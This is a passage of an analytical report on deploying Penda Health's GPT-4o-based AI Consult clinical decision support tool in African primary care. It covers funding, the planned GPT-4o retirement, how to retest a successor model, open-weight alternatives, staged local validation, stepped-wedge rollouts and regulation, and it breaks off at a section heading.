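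Broader estimates do not narrow this down much. Rethink Priorities' *AI for health*, a survey of organisations in the field, includes exploratory cost-effectiveness estimates that differ by a factor of more than 1,000. It identifies decision support as one of the most promising kinds of tool and finds that organisations working in low- and middle-income countries tend to do best. These findings are a reason to study decision support tools in those countries, but the estimates vary so widely that a product's category shows little about how cost-effective that product is.

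The Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation committed $60 million in February 2026 to evaluate health AI in low- and middle-income countries over three years, according to The Borgen Project, an American anti-poverty nonprofit. The programme covers LLMs in clinical settings, so a larger trial of AI Consult that measured costs as well as outcomes would seem to fit.

### Who would pay after the grants end

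Investors, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation paid for much of the work at Penda. A public health system that adopted the tool would need a more permanent source of funding.

Mateen wrote an essay in June 2026 on why grants so often run out before governments and insurers are ready to buy. He contrasts Africa with the United States, where the American Medical Association keeps a catalogue of codes for medical services. Once a service has a code, any insurer can set a price for it, and the developer no longer has to negotiate with every hospital. Few African countries have an equivalent, or a shared vocabulary for recording diagnoses. South Africa formally joined SNOMED CT, the largest such vocabulary, only in May 2026. Developers therefore have to integrate with each record system separately and negotiate a new contract with each buyer.

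He is surely right about the integrations and contracts, but billing codes would probably help AI Consult less than they help, say, a scan-reading program. A scan is a separate service that an insurer can pay for, whereas AI Consult runs in the background of an ordinary visit and costs a few cents each time. An insurer would be more likely to add that cost to the fee for the visit, and public clinics with fixed budgets don't bill for visits at all. A code also doesn't give anyone a reason to pay. An insurer or a finance ministry would want to see healthier patients or lower spending, and so far the trial has shown only a modest saving on antibiotics.

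Two aid organisations, Living Goods and CARE, told a meeting during the 2026 World Health Assembly that governments must first lead and fund the data, standards and governance on which AI tools depend (Nkosi, 2026, *Governments must fund data, standards and governance before scaling AI*). Participants said AI projects remain at the pilot stage because data are poor and record systems cannot exchange information. The organisations' advice is sensible, but it shifts the largest costs to governments, whose budgets have the least room for them.

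Governments have shown interest but have not committed much money. In November 2026, the Kenyan Ministry of Health's *PS Oluga Explores Opportunities for AI in Healthcare Delivery* described exploratory talks on using AI to improve clinical decisions and disease surveillance.

Donors are moving faster. The Gates Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years. *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (allAfrica, 2026) puts the share for health care at about 40%, which would be some $400 million. The money would support work ranging from decision support for frontline workers to drug discovery. The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, cautions that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

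Technology companies mostly give support in kind. Amazon's cloud business has promised $100 million in cloud credits and AI tools for health projects, and Kenyan providers are among the participants (Whitehead, 2026, *AWS Commits $100m in Cloud and AI Credits to Health Projects*). Credits can cover computing and hosting, which is one of the smallest costs in the budget for a tool like AI Consult, but they can't be used to pay trainers or repair a clinic's power supply.

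### Horizon 1000

The largest programme resembling Mateen's proposal is Horizon 1000, which the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced on 20 January 2026. They committed $50 million in "funding, technology, and technical support" to reach 1,000 African primary care clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028 (OpenAI, *Horizon 1000*, 2026). The programme starts in Rwanda. Bill Gates said it would later expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, and called the $50 million "just the beginning" (Cullinan, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*, 2026).

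The programme does not appear to use AI Consult. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Gates's essay, *Expanding access to health care through AI* (2026), mentions the tool. The essay discusses AI tools for clinics, communities and people's homes in general terms. Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, told the World Economic Forum that her country wants decision support for its more than 60,000 community health workers, about 70% of whose cases are malaria. These workers need something rather different from a program that checks a clinical officer's notes.

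PATH has also been studying a separate tool for community health workers. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares five models, including GPT-4o, with local clinicians on 5,609 clinical questions collected from 101 of these workers. Mateen is a co-author. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* describes a "silent" trial in Rwanda, in which the model's advice isn't used in patients' care, as a step towards a tool that PATH would propose to the government. Neither study is evidence that Horizon 1000 has chosen PATH's tool. Kenya is on the list of later countries, so Horizon 1000 could use AI Consult there, but nobody has announced such a plan.

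Progress is hard to judge. In July 2026, six months after the launch, Rwanda's *New Times* listed the programme among Gates-funded projects in an article that allAfrica republished as *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026). The article describes a pilot in Rwanda and a plan to reach 1,000 clinics by 2028, but does not give the number reached so far.

The budget averages $50,000 per clinic, though some of that will come as technology and advice instead of cash, and some will go to the surrounding communities. At a clinic with 2,000 visits a month, $50,000 would pay for 52 years of AI Consult's GPT-4o use. More realistically, about $15,000 would go to a record system and initial training at Penda's prices, leaving $35,000 for equipment, connections, support and supervision. That could well be enough to get a clinic started.

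Some clinics would need to spend much of the money on basics. Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, warned at the same forum that many African primary care clinics lack internet access and some lack power. The Global Fund has invested $170 million over four years in software that screens for tuberculosis, which shows that donors will pay for medical AI on a large scale. The refugee camps Sands described had no radiologists to read the X-rays, so the software did a job that nobody else could do. AI Consult gives a second opinion to a clinician who is already there, so its value is harder to demonstrate to whoever has to pay once the programme's money runs out.

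## Dependence on GPT-4o and its retirement

OpenAI plans to shut down the last two text versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, seven months after the Kenyan trial's publication. AI Consult will then need another model, and health ministries will be unable to buy the version that the trial tested. The fourth premise of the case for deployment is that a successor model can work at least as well. Nobody appears to have published a test of this premise, though it may well be true.

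### Who owns the tool's three parts

EasyClinic owns the record system and worked with Penda to design the rule that triggers the model and the screens that show the advice. The full prompt is public on Zenodo, a free research repository. OpenAI owns GPT-4o and has not released its weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model elsewhere. Agweyu and colleagues used the model through OpenAI's API, a paid service that takes requests from other companies' software.

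Penda tuned the prompt by watching how GPT-4o responded to it, so a ministry's free copy is worth less once GPT-4o is gone.

### Three months' notice

OpenAI announced GPT-4o's shutdown on 14 October 2026, 92 days ahead, and named GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. The shutdown date was unchanged in mid-November. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, and its schedule gives no such concern for GPT-4o. The minimum is three months for specialised variants and image models, but GPT-4o's text versions don't seem to be either. OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5. The same notice would have kept GPT-4o available until mid-April 2027.

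OpenAI warned developers by email that the oldest version of GPT-4o, from May 2024, would shut down on 23 October 2026, according to a copy that a user posted on the company's developer forum under the title *Deprecation notice*. In July 2026, a developer in that thread listed the two later versions among the models that would remain available after that year's shutdowns, but added that OpenAI might announce more shutdowns at short notice.

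OpenAI says that customers may "in some cases" be able to reserve dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. It lists no price and asks customers to contact its sales team. Penda would be an unusual customer because the reserved hardware would be idle most of the time. In the 2025 study, its software made a little over 8,000 calls a day, or about one every 11 seconds, and each took under three seconds on average. A large international deployment would use the hardware more fully but would still have to change models eventually.

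A model can also be retired before a trial of it is published. OpenAI released the first GPT-5 version in August 2025 and will shut it down on 11 December 2026, 16 months later. The Kenyan trial took almost 14 months from its first patient to publication. A GPT-5 trial of the same length would have had to start within about two months of the model's release to be published before the shutdown. The much larger trial that Agweyu and colleagues call for would probably take longer.

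### Which version the trial tested

Agweyu and colleagues describe their model as the "May 2025 release" of GPT-4o. The forum thread's lists of live and retired OpenAI models contain no GPT-4o text version with that date. They suggest these candidates:

| Version | Shutdown date | Possible link to the trial |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | "2025" is a misprint for "2024" |
| August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | The 2025 study used it |
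| November 2024 | 14 January 2027 | None known |
| "chatgpt-4o-latest" | 17 February 2026 | This name pointed to whichever version ChatGPT was using, which could have changed in May 2025 |

The trial seems most likely to have used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI names that version as the model in the 2025 study, which ended four days before the trial began, and Agweyu and colleagues call the tool in that study "almost identical" to theirs. The plain name "gpt-4o" also points to the August version in the forum list, so a request for "gpt-4o" in May 2025 would probably have gone to that version. PATH's summary of the trial protocol doesn't name a version, and it came out in March 2025, too early to be a reliable guide to the version used in May. Penda's records of its calls to OpenAI should show which version the trial used.

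The Nigerian study documented its model better. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of trials in economics, lists the model as the 12 September 2024 version of o1-mini. That is more specific than the "GPT4" in the study's reproducibility package, and probably correct. If so, the Nigerian results come from a different model from Penda's, which makes them weaker evidence about AI Consult. Such evidence also becomes outdated quickly. According to the forum list, OpenAI shut down o1-mini in October 2025, so the model was no longer available when Abaluck and colleagues published their working paper in January 2026.

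Penda has not said publicly which model AI Consult runs on now. Michigan Public's July 2026 story describes the tool as still in use but mentions GPT-4o only in connection with the trial. The alert about the infant's heart rate came months after the trial, so a newer model may have produced it. If Penda still uses GPT-4o, as of early December it had less than six weeks to choose and test a successor.

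### Whether the results carry over to a newer model

Agweyu and colleagues write that newer versions are likely to have better reasoning and safety filtering, and that readers should treat the trial as a "temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability".

Newer models almost certainly have greater general ability than GPT-4o. OpenAI reports that its models' score on HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations graded against criteria written by physicians, doubled between GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes another substantial gain between two models released in March and May 2026. The version of ChatGPT for clinicians that OpenAI launched in January 2026 used GPT-5 models, according to Axios' *ChatGPT unveils new health tool for doctors* (2026).

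The named replacement, however, comes from OpenAI's cheapest range. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, the page for the previous Luna model, describes a model for "cost-sensitive, high-volume workloads" that roughly corresponds to the earlier "nano" models. Penda would be replacing an old flagship model with a new small one. The new model may still be better, but improvements from one flagship to the next don't show that it is.

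OpenAI also argues that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor" in tools like this one, and that the hard part is now putting them to use. If so, a better model will do little for patients unless clinicians also act on more of its advice. Supporters can't consistently argue both that the model was already good enough and that a newer one will produce the benefit the trial did not find.

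The trial's safety figures depend on the alert thresholds as well as the model's general ability. The panel rated 4.2% of red-alert advice as unsafe, a percentage that depends on which notes triggered a red alert. Korom and colleagues describe setting these thresholds as "primarily a prompt engineering problem", and Penda solved it only for GPT-4o. Another model may apply the same definitions more strictly or more loosely.

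A stricter model would interrupt clinicians more often. If the share of visits that begin with a red response rose from 35% to 45%, Penda would have over 100 more such visits a day, and clinicians who see too many alerts begin to ignore them. A more capable model could easily cause such an increase, because it might find even more gaps in patients' histories than GPT-4o did before Penda loosened its rule on such gaps.

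A replacement that warned less readily than GPT-4o would be more dangerous than a stricter one, because the clinician would see a green check mark where GPT-4o would have shown a warning, and nobody would notice the difference.

The closest evidence from Penda comes from the two newer models that Korom and colleagues used to rate notes. With the same notes and instructions, GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 19.4% fall in diagnostic errors and o3's showed 16.4%. For investigations, the figures were 9.9% for GPT-4.1 and 13.7% for o3. The fairly small differences are mildly reassuring. But both models were filling in a detailed form about finished notes, which is a different task from deciding when to interrupt a clinician, and neither comparison included GPT-4o.

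Developers in the forum thread also complained that a December 2025 version of one of OpenAI's speech models followed instructions less reliably than the March version it was meant to replace. These complaints may not be representative, since people who are happy with an upgrade rarely post about it, and they concern a speech model rather than a clinical tool. But a similar decline would matter for AI Consult, which depends heavily on a model following long instructions exactly.

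Much of what Penda learned about implementing the tool should still apply if the model changes, including the need to type notes during the visit and to coach clinicians. The frequency of alerts and the share of unsafe advice would need to be measured again.

### A retest with the trial's own notes

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before switching. The entries, advice and alert colours that Agweyu and colleagues have promised to deposit are an unusually good set for this. A retest could go as follows:

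1. Send a sample of the stored notes through GPT-4o twice more, with the trial's prompt and settings, to see how often it disagrees with itself.
2. Send the same notes through the new model and compare the colours.
3. Have physicians review the disagreements, without knowing which model wrote which advice, together with a random sample of the agreements.
4. Adjust the prompt if necessary, then repeat the comparison on notes that played no part in the adjustment.
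5. Run the new model in Penda's shadow mode, in which the software logs alerts without displaying them, before any clinician sees its advice.

The first step, which has to happen before 14 January, is to measure how often GPT-4o gives the same note a different colour on a second try, as it sometimes will even at a temperature of 0.1. Without that measurement, nobody will be able to separate the effect of the new model from ordinary variation in the old one. At about 0.8 cents a call and five calls a visit, as in the earlier example, sending 2,000 visits through GPT-4o twice would cost about $160.

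Penda and PATH are probably the only organisations that could do this in time. The public deposit of the data is due by June 2027, after GPT-4o's shutdown. Researchers can request the data earlier, but the review may take up to two months, so anyone who applied in early December might not receive the notes until after the shutdown.

The comparison of colours needs to be note by note. An invented example with 1,000 notes shows why:

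| | New model: green | New model: yellow | New model: red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: green | 250 | 60 | 10 | 320 |
| GPT-4o: yellow | 50 | 290 | 60 | 400 |
| GPT-4o: red | 5 | 75 | 200 | 280 |
| Total | 305 | 425 | 270 | 1,000 |

The number of red alerts falls only from 280 to 270, but the new model drops 80 of the old alerts and adds 70 others, so the totals alone would hide most of the change. The physicians would start with the 150 notes that only one model marked red. They would also need to read some of the 200 that both marked red, because the advice could differ, and some that both marked green, because both could be wrong.

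Physicians would have to review many alerts to compare the safety of the two models' advice. If they rated 1,000 of the new model's red alerts, as the trial's panel did for GPT-4o, the standard formula suggests that they would reliably detect a rise in unsafe advice from 4.2% to about 7% but would probably miss a rise to 5%. The same physicians should also rate some of GPT-4o's old advice, mixed in at random, because physicians in the 2025 study agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Differences between a new panel's ratings and the old panel's could therefore easily reflect the panels more than the models.

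This work is affordable. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* put the cost of a clinician's answer at $3.35. If a review costs the same, reviewing each of 1,000 alerts twice would cost $6,700. PATH also gained experience in comparing models through the Rwandan study by Rutunda and colleagues.

Penda would also need to check some technical settings. It preferred GPT-4o to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because fast advice mattered more than subtle advice. GPT-5.6 Luna can reason this way, and GPT-6 Luna presumably can too. The intermediate steps take time and could use up much of AI Consult's 1,024-token limit before the advice begins. Some reasoning models also don't accept a temperature setting, so Penda might be unable to reproduce the trial's setting of 0.1.

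A more basic weakness of the retest is that clinicians wrote the stored notes while responding to GPT-4o. If an officer ordered a blood test because of an early alert, the later entries reflect that alert. Notes from the control arm avoid this problem but come without stored advice from GPT-4o. Replaying old notes also cannot show how officers would react to a new model's wording, or whether their patients would do better. Answering those questions requires live use, ideally with the new model switched on first for randomly chosen officers.

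### What a replacement would cost

The price of the model is no obstacle to switching. In March 2026 UsagePricing, a price-comparison site, still listed GPT-4o at $2.50 and $10 per million tokens read and written. GPT-6 Luna's predecessor gives an idea of what the replacement might cost. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* sets the price of GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 and $1.20 from 30 July 2026, and that of the larger GPT-5.6 Terra at $2 and $12. For the earlier hypothetical visit with five calls, these prices give:

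| Model | Cost per visit | With 1,000 reasoning tokens per call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 cents | Not a reasoning model |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 cents | 9.6 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 cents | 1.0 cents |

If GPT-6 Luna costs about the same as its predecessor and doesn't use reasoning tokens, Penda's annual bill for the model would fall from about $16,000 to under $1,500. The saving would pay for the physicians' reviews within six months. Penda could instead keep spending about 4 cents a visit and use a model of Terra's class. That seems the better choice if the retest shows that Luna misses alerts, because catching them matters much more than saving a few cents a visit.

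### Other suppliers and open-weight models

Since AI Consult uses a general model with a prompt, Penda could send the same notes to another company's model. This would protect it if OpenAI raised prices, had an outage or withdrew a model at short notice. But a second model would need its own testing and probably its own version of the prompt. An untested backup could do more harm than an outage, because the clinic would keep receiving advice that nobody had checked. A health system with a small technical team may do better with one well-tested model and a plan for working without alerts for a few days.

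Users of open-weight models depend less on the developer because they can keep a copy of the published weights and run it indefinitely. The Kenyan vignette benchmark compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases. OpenAI will have shut down two of them, o3 and GPT-4.1, by mid-January 2027, but anyone with the hardware will still be able to run the two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's MedGemma, on the same cases.

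The hardware required depends on the model's size. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters (the individual weights) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. The largest MedGemma has 27 billion parameters, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, or about 14 if compressed to half a byte, with some loss of quality. The compressed version fits on one good graphics card. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs about 671 gigabytes even at one byte each, so it requires a large server in a data centre. Both models date from 2025, and stronger open-weight models have appeared since.

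Local hardware would be hard to justify on cost. Assuming a $3,000 computer in each clinic, replaced every five years, the hardware would cost each clinic $50 a month before electricity and repairs. For a clinic with 2,000 visits a month, GPT-4o costs $80 a month, and a model at GPT-5.6 Luna's price would cost about $7. One server shared by the whole network would be cheaper per clinic, but the clinics would again depend on their internet connections. Because Penda's clinics are open 24 hours a day, somebody would also have to be on call at night in case the server failed.

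The better reasons to run a model locally are that patients' notes would stay within the health system and that nobody else could retire the model. A country that spent two years testing a tool could keep using exactly what it had tested. It would keep that model's mistakes and would eventually want a better one, but it could choose when to switch and how long to test the replacement.

A ministry could get much of this benefit without buying hardware by renting an open-weight model from a hosting company. If the company stopped offering the model, another could run the same weights. The ministry should still repeat a small part of the retest after switching, because hosts may compress a model differently. For a programme meant to cover many countries, this seems a sensible second option to test alongside OpenAI's replacement, provided the open-weight model does as well on the trial's notes.

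## Testing the tool in each new health system

The fifth premise of the case for deployment is that AI Consult will work outside Penda's clinics. Penda can test a replacement for GPT-4o on its own stored notes, but if a health ministry in another country adopted the tool, nearly everything else would change too, including the patients, staff, record system, guidelines and perhaps the language.

### What would have to be true elsewhere

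AI Consult needs a clinician who types notes while the patient is in the room and an internet connection that works several times per visit, and many clinics have neither. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, a July 2026 journal article, Mwaniki and colleagues write that Kenya is expanding electronic records nationally, so some of its public clinics may soon have the records the tool needs. Rwanda's community health workers are further from meeting these requirements. A smartphone app that guides their decisions had reached 1,500 of roughly 60,000 workers by December 2024, according to *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, the protocol for PATH's silent study there.

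A new country would also need its own guidelines in the prompt, though this may matter less than it seems. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that the first version of AI Consult almost always gave advice consistent with Kenyan guidelines, even without a summary of them in its prompt, and that its invented content came mostly from misread acronyms and drug names. Guidelines don't cover the abbreviations local clinicians use, so a ministry should collect these and the brand names of the drugs it stocks before testing anything else.

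Patients' diseases and ages may differ too. About 60% of the trial's patients had a feverish or infectious illness, but only 59 of 9,347 received a malaria drug. In Rwanda, by contrast, a fifth of the questions that Rutunda and colleagues collected from community health workers were about malaria. Only 136 of the trial's patients (1.5%) were over 55. At the usual rate, about three of them would have had a treatment failure, so the trial provides almost no evidence about older people, who often have several diseases and take several medicines.

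Penda's clinical officers can send a patient to a laboratory and a pharmacy, but advice to order a blood count or switch antibiotics is useless in a rural clinic that can do neither. Clinicians' training also affects safety, because they are supposed to reject bad advice. The health workers in Kano were only slightly better than chance at choosing which suggestions to adopt.

Language is a smaller problem in Kenya, where clinicians train and write their notes in English. In the Rwandan study, doctors preferred to answer questions in English but nurses preferred Kinyarwanda. A tool for those nurses would have to work in Kinyarwanda, which has far less text than English for a model to learn from.

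### Whether weaker clinics would gain more

Agweyu and colleagues argue that results from a private urban network may not hold in rural or public clinics, which have different patients, staffing and infrastructure. But they also argue that the tool "might yield greater benefit" in clinics with fewer resources, because Penda's audits, peer review and feedback probably left it less to correct.

Both points can be right, because the benefit depends on more than the number of errors. The clinician has to type the relevant facts in time, the model has to notice the problem, the clinician has to act, and the clinic has to have the right test or drug. An invented example shows how these steps combine:

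| Invented example, per 1,000 visits | Well-run urban clinic | Struggling rural clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors without the tool | 50 | 100 |
| Share the tool flags in time | 80% | 50% |
| Share of those the clinician acts on | 50% | 40% |
| Share of those the clinic can put right | 90% | 60% |
| Errors corrected | 18 | 12 |

The rural clinic makes twice as many errors but corrects a third fewer. If its staff typed their notes promptly and the tool flagged 80% of errors there too, it would correct 19 errors, slightly more than the other clinic. So weaker clinics may gain more from the tool only after someone has paid to improve them.

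The study in Kano is the closest thing to a test of the claim that the tool will help more where health workers make more errors. The health workers' original plans needed many corrections, but Abaluck and colleagues found that a model's advice made little difference. This doesn't settle whether the claim holds for AI Consult, but it should make supporters less confident in it.

In the University of Birmingham press release, Riley uses the same reasoning to urge caution about richer countries. Standards of care there are already high, so the tool would probably find fewer errors to catch. Patients there would also be much older than those in the trial.

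### Sixteen clinics in one network

The estimated effect favoured the tool in 14 of the trial's 16 clinics. Those estimates are not independent, and even if they were, they would be weak evidence about clinics that Penda doesn't run. All 16 clinics are in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu, and they share an owner, a record system, a prompt and a system of audits. Officers also move between them. If the tool works only where managers regularly audit notes, for example, we could not learn this from the trial, because every clinic in it has such audits.

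The trial leaves a lot of uncertainty even about a seventeenth Penda clinic. The pooled odds ratio was 0.76. On the logarithmic scale, its standard error is about 0.21, and the estimated standard deviation between clinics is 0.22. A rough 95% range for the effect in a new clinic is therefore

ln(0.76) ± 1.96 × √(0.21² + 0.22²)

which corresponds to odds ratios from about 0.4 to 1.4. The new clinic could see its failures more than halved or raised by a third.

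For a clinic outside Penda, the formula needs another term under the square root for the variation between networks. Researchers need data from several networks to estimate that term, and the trial had only one. With the term included, the range for a public clinic in Nigeria would be wider than 0.4 to 1.4, but nobody knows how much wider.

### Written cases in Rwanda and Kenya

Studies of written cases have covered more places than the trial. Rutunda and colleagues trained 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts to describe cases in voice messages. The workers sent 7,143 questions, and nurses rejected more than a fifth as inaudible, incomplete or badly structured, leaving 5,609. Local doctors and senior nurses answered most of these, as did five models. Six senior doctors then rated the answers to a random sample of the questions on 11 five-point scales. The researchers dropped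 the questions on which the raters could not agree, which left 506.

On the questions in English, GPT-4o averaged 4.53 and the best model, Google's Gemini 2, averaged 4.56. All five models outscored the local clinicians on every scale, and Gemini 2 beat them by 0.83 points on average. The raters seemed to like the models' longer, more structured answers. Bad questions had been removed before the test, which nobody would do in daily use.

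For 105 of the questions, the researchers used Kinyarwanda throughout. The models scored an average of 0.15 points lower on these than on the English questions, but still higher than the clinicians. Some of that small gap could be chance, because each language had different questions, chosen at random. Answers in Kinyarwanda also used about 30% more tokens, so a limit like AI Consult's 1,024 tokens would leave room for less advice.

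The average excludes Meditron-70B, an open-weight medical model whose output in Kinyarwanda was unusable. The paper's results section lists DeepSeek-R1, another open-weight model, among the four that could work in Kinyarwanda, but the methods section describes it as unable to do so. A ministry considering an open-weight model should check early whether it works in the local language.

The Kenyan study used cases written by 145 nurses in three counties. Fifty-one doctors, just over half of them with less than a year's experience, answered the cases by hand. The doctors averaged 2.86 out of 5 for agreement with guidelines, while the five models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72. The best model, OpenAI's o3, also scored higher than the doctors for fitting its advice to local culture and resources (4.86 versus 4.33).

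The comparison is somewhat lopsided. The researchers asked the doctors to reply as if advising a nurse, but told the models to answer as "a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya". The doctors typically wrote 100 words, while the models wrote between 377 and 1,015. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were not equivalent and that a short answer may be a sensible response to scarce drugs and busy staff. The study was in English only and did not test GPT-4o.

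These results make it unlikely that current models lack basic information about African primary care, but they are much weaker evidence that patients would benefit. In Kenya, models outscored doctors on written tests, yet the trial did not show that patients did better when their clinician had one. Studies like these also go out of date quickly. For example, Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, examined how ChatGPT-3.5, a model older than GPT-4o, affected Nigerian health workers' answers.

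Written cases are most useful as a cheap first check. *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for building test questions from Kenya's national guidelines and reports gaps in models' performance on localised cases. Another country could build questions from its own guidelines before sending any patient's notes to a model.

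### A telephone hotline in Nigeria

PATH has also tested a way for health workers to consult an LLM without a computer or internet access. Its *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a free phone line, run with the Canadian social enterprise Viamo, that community health extension workers in Kano and Oyo states can call from a basic phone. The workers describe the patient, and an LLM answers aloud. The study began in June 2025 with 100 workers and was to continue until they had logged about 3,000 patient encounters.

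Nobody appears to have published results for the hotline, although PATH's *Large language models for health equity*, the page for the wider project, lists a study protocol. Good results would be encouraging for rural health care but would not show that AI Consult works there. The hotline helps only workers who decide to call it. Penda dropped AI Consult's button because it had the same weakness.

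### Local validation in four stages

In March 2026, Okumu argued for caution in Devex, a development news outlet. Two studies of the same tool in Kenya had produced different results, and he questioned whether people were being honest about "the distance still to travel". If results can differ within one Nairobi network, a ministry elsewhere has good reason to collect its own evidence before relying on the tool. It could do this in stages, each exposing more patients to the tool than the last.

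The ministry would start by running the tool silently, as in Penda's shadow mode. From the logs, it could learn how often calls to the model fail, whether clinicians type before the patient leaves, and how many alerts recommend drugs the clinic doesn't stock. PATH began its silent study in Rwanda in July 2025 and expected results that September, but none seem to be public.

Before the tool runs silently, the ministry should settle the ethical question of who responds when it flags an emergency. The young adult with chest pain who died during Penda's 2025 study was in the group whose alerts were hidden.

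Local physicians would next review a sample of the logged advice. If 7.8% of it is harmful, as in the first version at Penda, the margin of error for 300 records is

1.96 × √(0.078 × 0.922 / 300) ≈ 0.030

or 3 percentage points either way, so the estimate would run from about 5% to 11%. Rutunda and colleagues paid their raters $9.17 per assessment. At that price, with two physicians reading each record:

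| Records reviewed | Margin of error | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 points | $1,800 |
| 300 | 3.0 points | $5,500 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 points | $18,300 |

Reviewing 300 records would reveal whether harmful advice was twice as common as in Kenya, but little else. If 60 of the records were for children under 5, the margin of error for those children would be about 7 percentage points. A ministry that wanted to be confident that the rate was below 10% would need about 570 records if the true rate were 7.8%. A dangerous mistake that appeared in none of the 300 records could still occur as often as once in every 100 visits.

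The formula accounts only for chance. Reviewers' strictness may matter more, as the gap between Penda's own audit and the later physicians' review suggests. The physicians should therefore also use the same scale to rate what clinicians planned without the tool. A strict physician will mark down both, but the difference between the two ratings will still be informative.

The next step is a limited launch in a few clinics where clinicians see the advice and can act on it. The Nigerian hotline trial is a good model. Medical experts were to read each transcript within the hour, phone the health worker if the advice was unsafe, and help reach the patient to correct the treatment. This review would be too expensive to continue for long. In a clinic with 2,000 visits a month, if a third of visits produced a red alert, reviewing each one once at $9.17 would cost about $6,100 a month, compared with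 $80 for GPT-4o. Reviews in three clinics for a month or two would be affordable, and should be enough to learn whether clinicians follow good advice and reject bad advice.

Before the launch, the ministry should write down which results would stop the rollout. Otherwise, once it has trained the staff and paid for the integration, almost any result will look good enough to justify wider use.

### Randomising the order of a rollout

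allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026) reports Gates's warning that introducing AI in Africa only after richer countries have benefited would deepen health inequalities. This is a strong argument for deploying a tool that works, but when a tool's benefit is uncertain, it supports early testing in Africa more than early deployment.

A ministry could do both by drawing lots for the order in which clinics receive the tool. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge trial. With three groups of clinics, the schedule might be:

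| Clinics | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Off | On | On | On |
| Group B | Off | Off | On | On |
| Group C | Off | Off | Off | On |

Researchers would compare each clinic's results before and after it started using the tool, which removes the effect of lasting differences between clinics, such as serving a poorer neighbourhood. Differences of this kind affected the Kenyan trial's raw totals. In months 4 to 9, researchers would also compare clinics that had the tool with clinics still waiting for it, so that they didn't mistake the effects of a malaria season or a drug shortage for effects of the tool. The lottery matters because the keenest and best-equipped clinics would otherwise get the tool first.

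A rollout could also include more patients than any separate trial could afford to enrol. Mateen's figure for a conclusive trial is 139,000 patients, and one hundred clinics with 2,000 visits a month each would see that many in about three weeks. The number of clinics would then limit precision more than the number of patients, because each clinic's results change over time for reasons specific to that clinic, such as a new manager or a local outbreak.

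Nobody could phone that many patients twice, as the trial's research assistants did. The researchers would have to rely on return visits, referrals and hospital admissions in the records, and would miss patients who sought care elsewhere. Phoning a random sample from each clinic would show how many they were missing.

The most obvious ethical objection is that patients in Group C wait nine months for something that might help them. If a ministry could switch on the tool everywhere tomorrow, the delay would be deliberate, and only real doubt about the benefit could justify it. That doubt is reasonable after the Kenyan trial. In practice, most ministries would also have to introduce the tool in stages, because they would need to install record systems and train staff, and a lottery is a fair way to decide the order.

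Asking every patient for consent becomes impractical when a whole clinic switches on the tool. The Kenyan trial asked every patient for written consent, and 322 eligible patients declined. It also excluded 570 patients because their clinical officers had not agreed to take part. An ethics committee might waive individual consent if the risk is minimal, but part of the rollout's purpose would be to measure that risk. A reasonable compromise is to tell patients about the tool and let them ask the clinician to turn it off for their visit.

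There are also practical objections. Ministers may want their own districts served first, training may run late, and clinicians who have learned from the tool may transfer to clinics that are still waiting. Researchers can partly deal with delays by holding the lottery only among clinics that are ready and by analysing each clinic according to its scheduled date. If the supplier retires the model partway through, researchers will need to analyse the periods before and after the change separately, with less data for each.

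The schedule also assumes that every clinic will eventually get the tool. That makes it easier to persuade clinics to join but harder to stop the rollout if the results are bad. The ministry should therefore make each group's start depend on the results from clinics already using the tool, and give an independent safety board the power to cancel the next group's start. Group C would then get some protection in return for waiting.

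## Regulation and monitoring once the tool is in use

The last premise of the case for deployment is that someone in each country can supervise AI Consult, notice when its advice goes wrong, and correct it or switch it off. It is unclear who would do this in Kenya. Agweyu and colleagues report that the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices there, decided that the tool was outside its scope. The researchers therefore did not apply for the kind of exemption that trials of experimental devices need in some other countries.

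### The Board's decision

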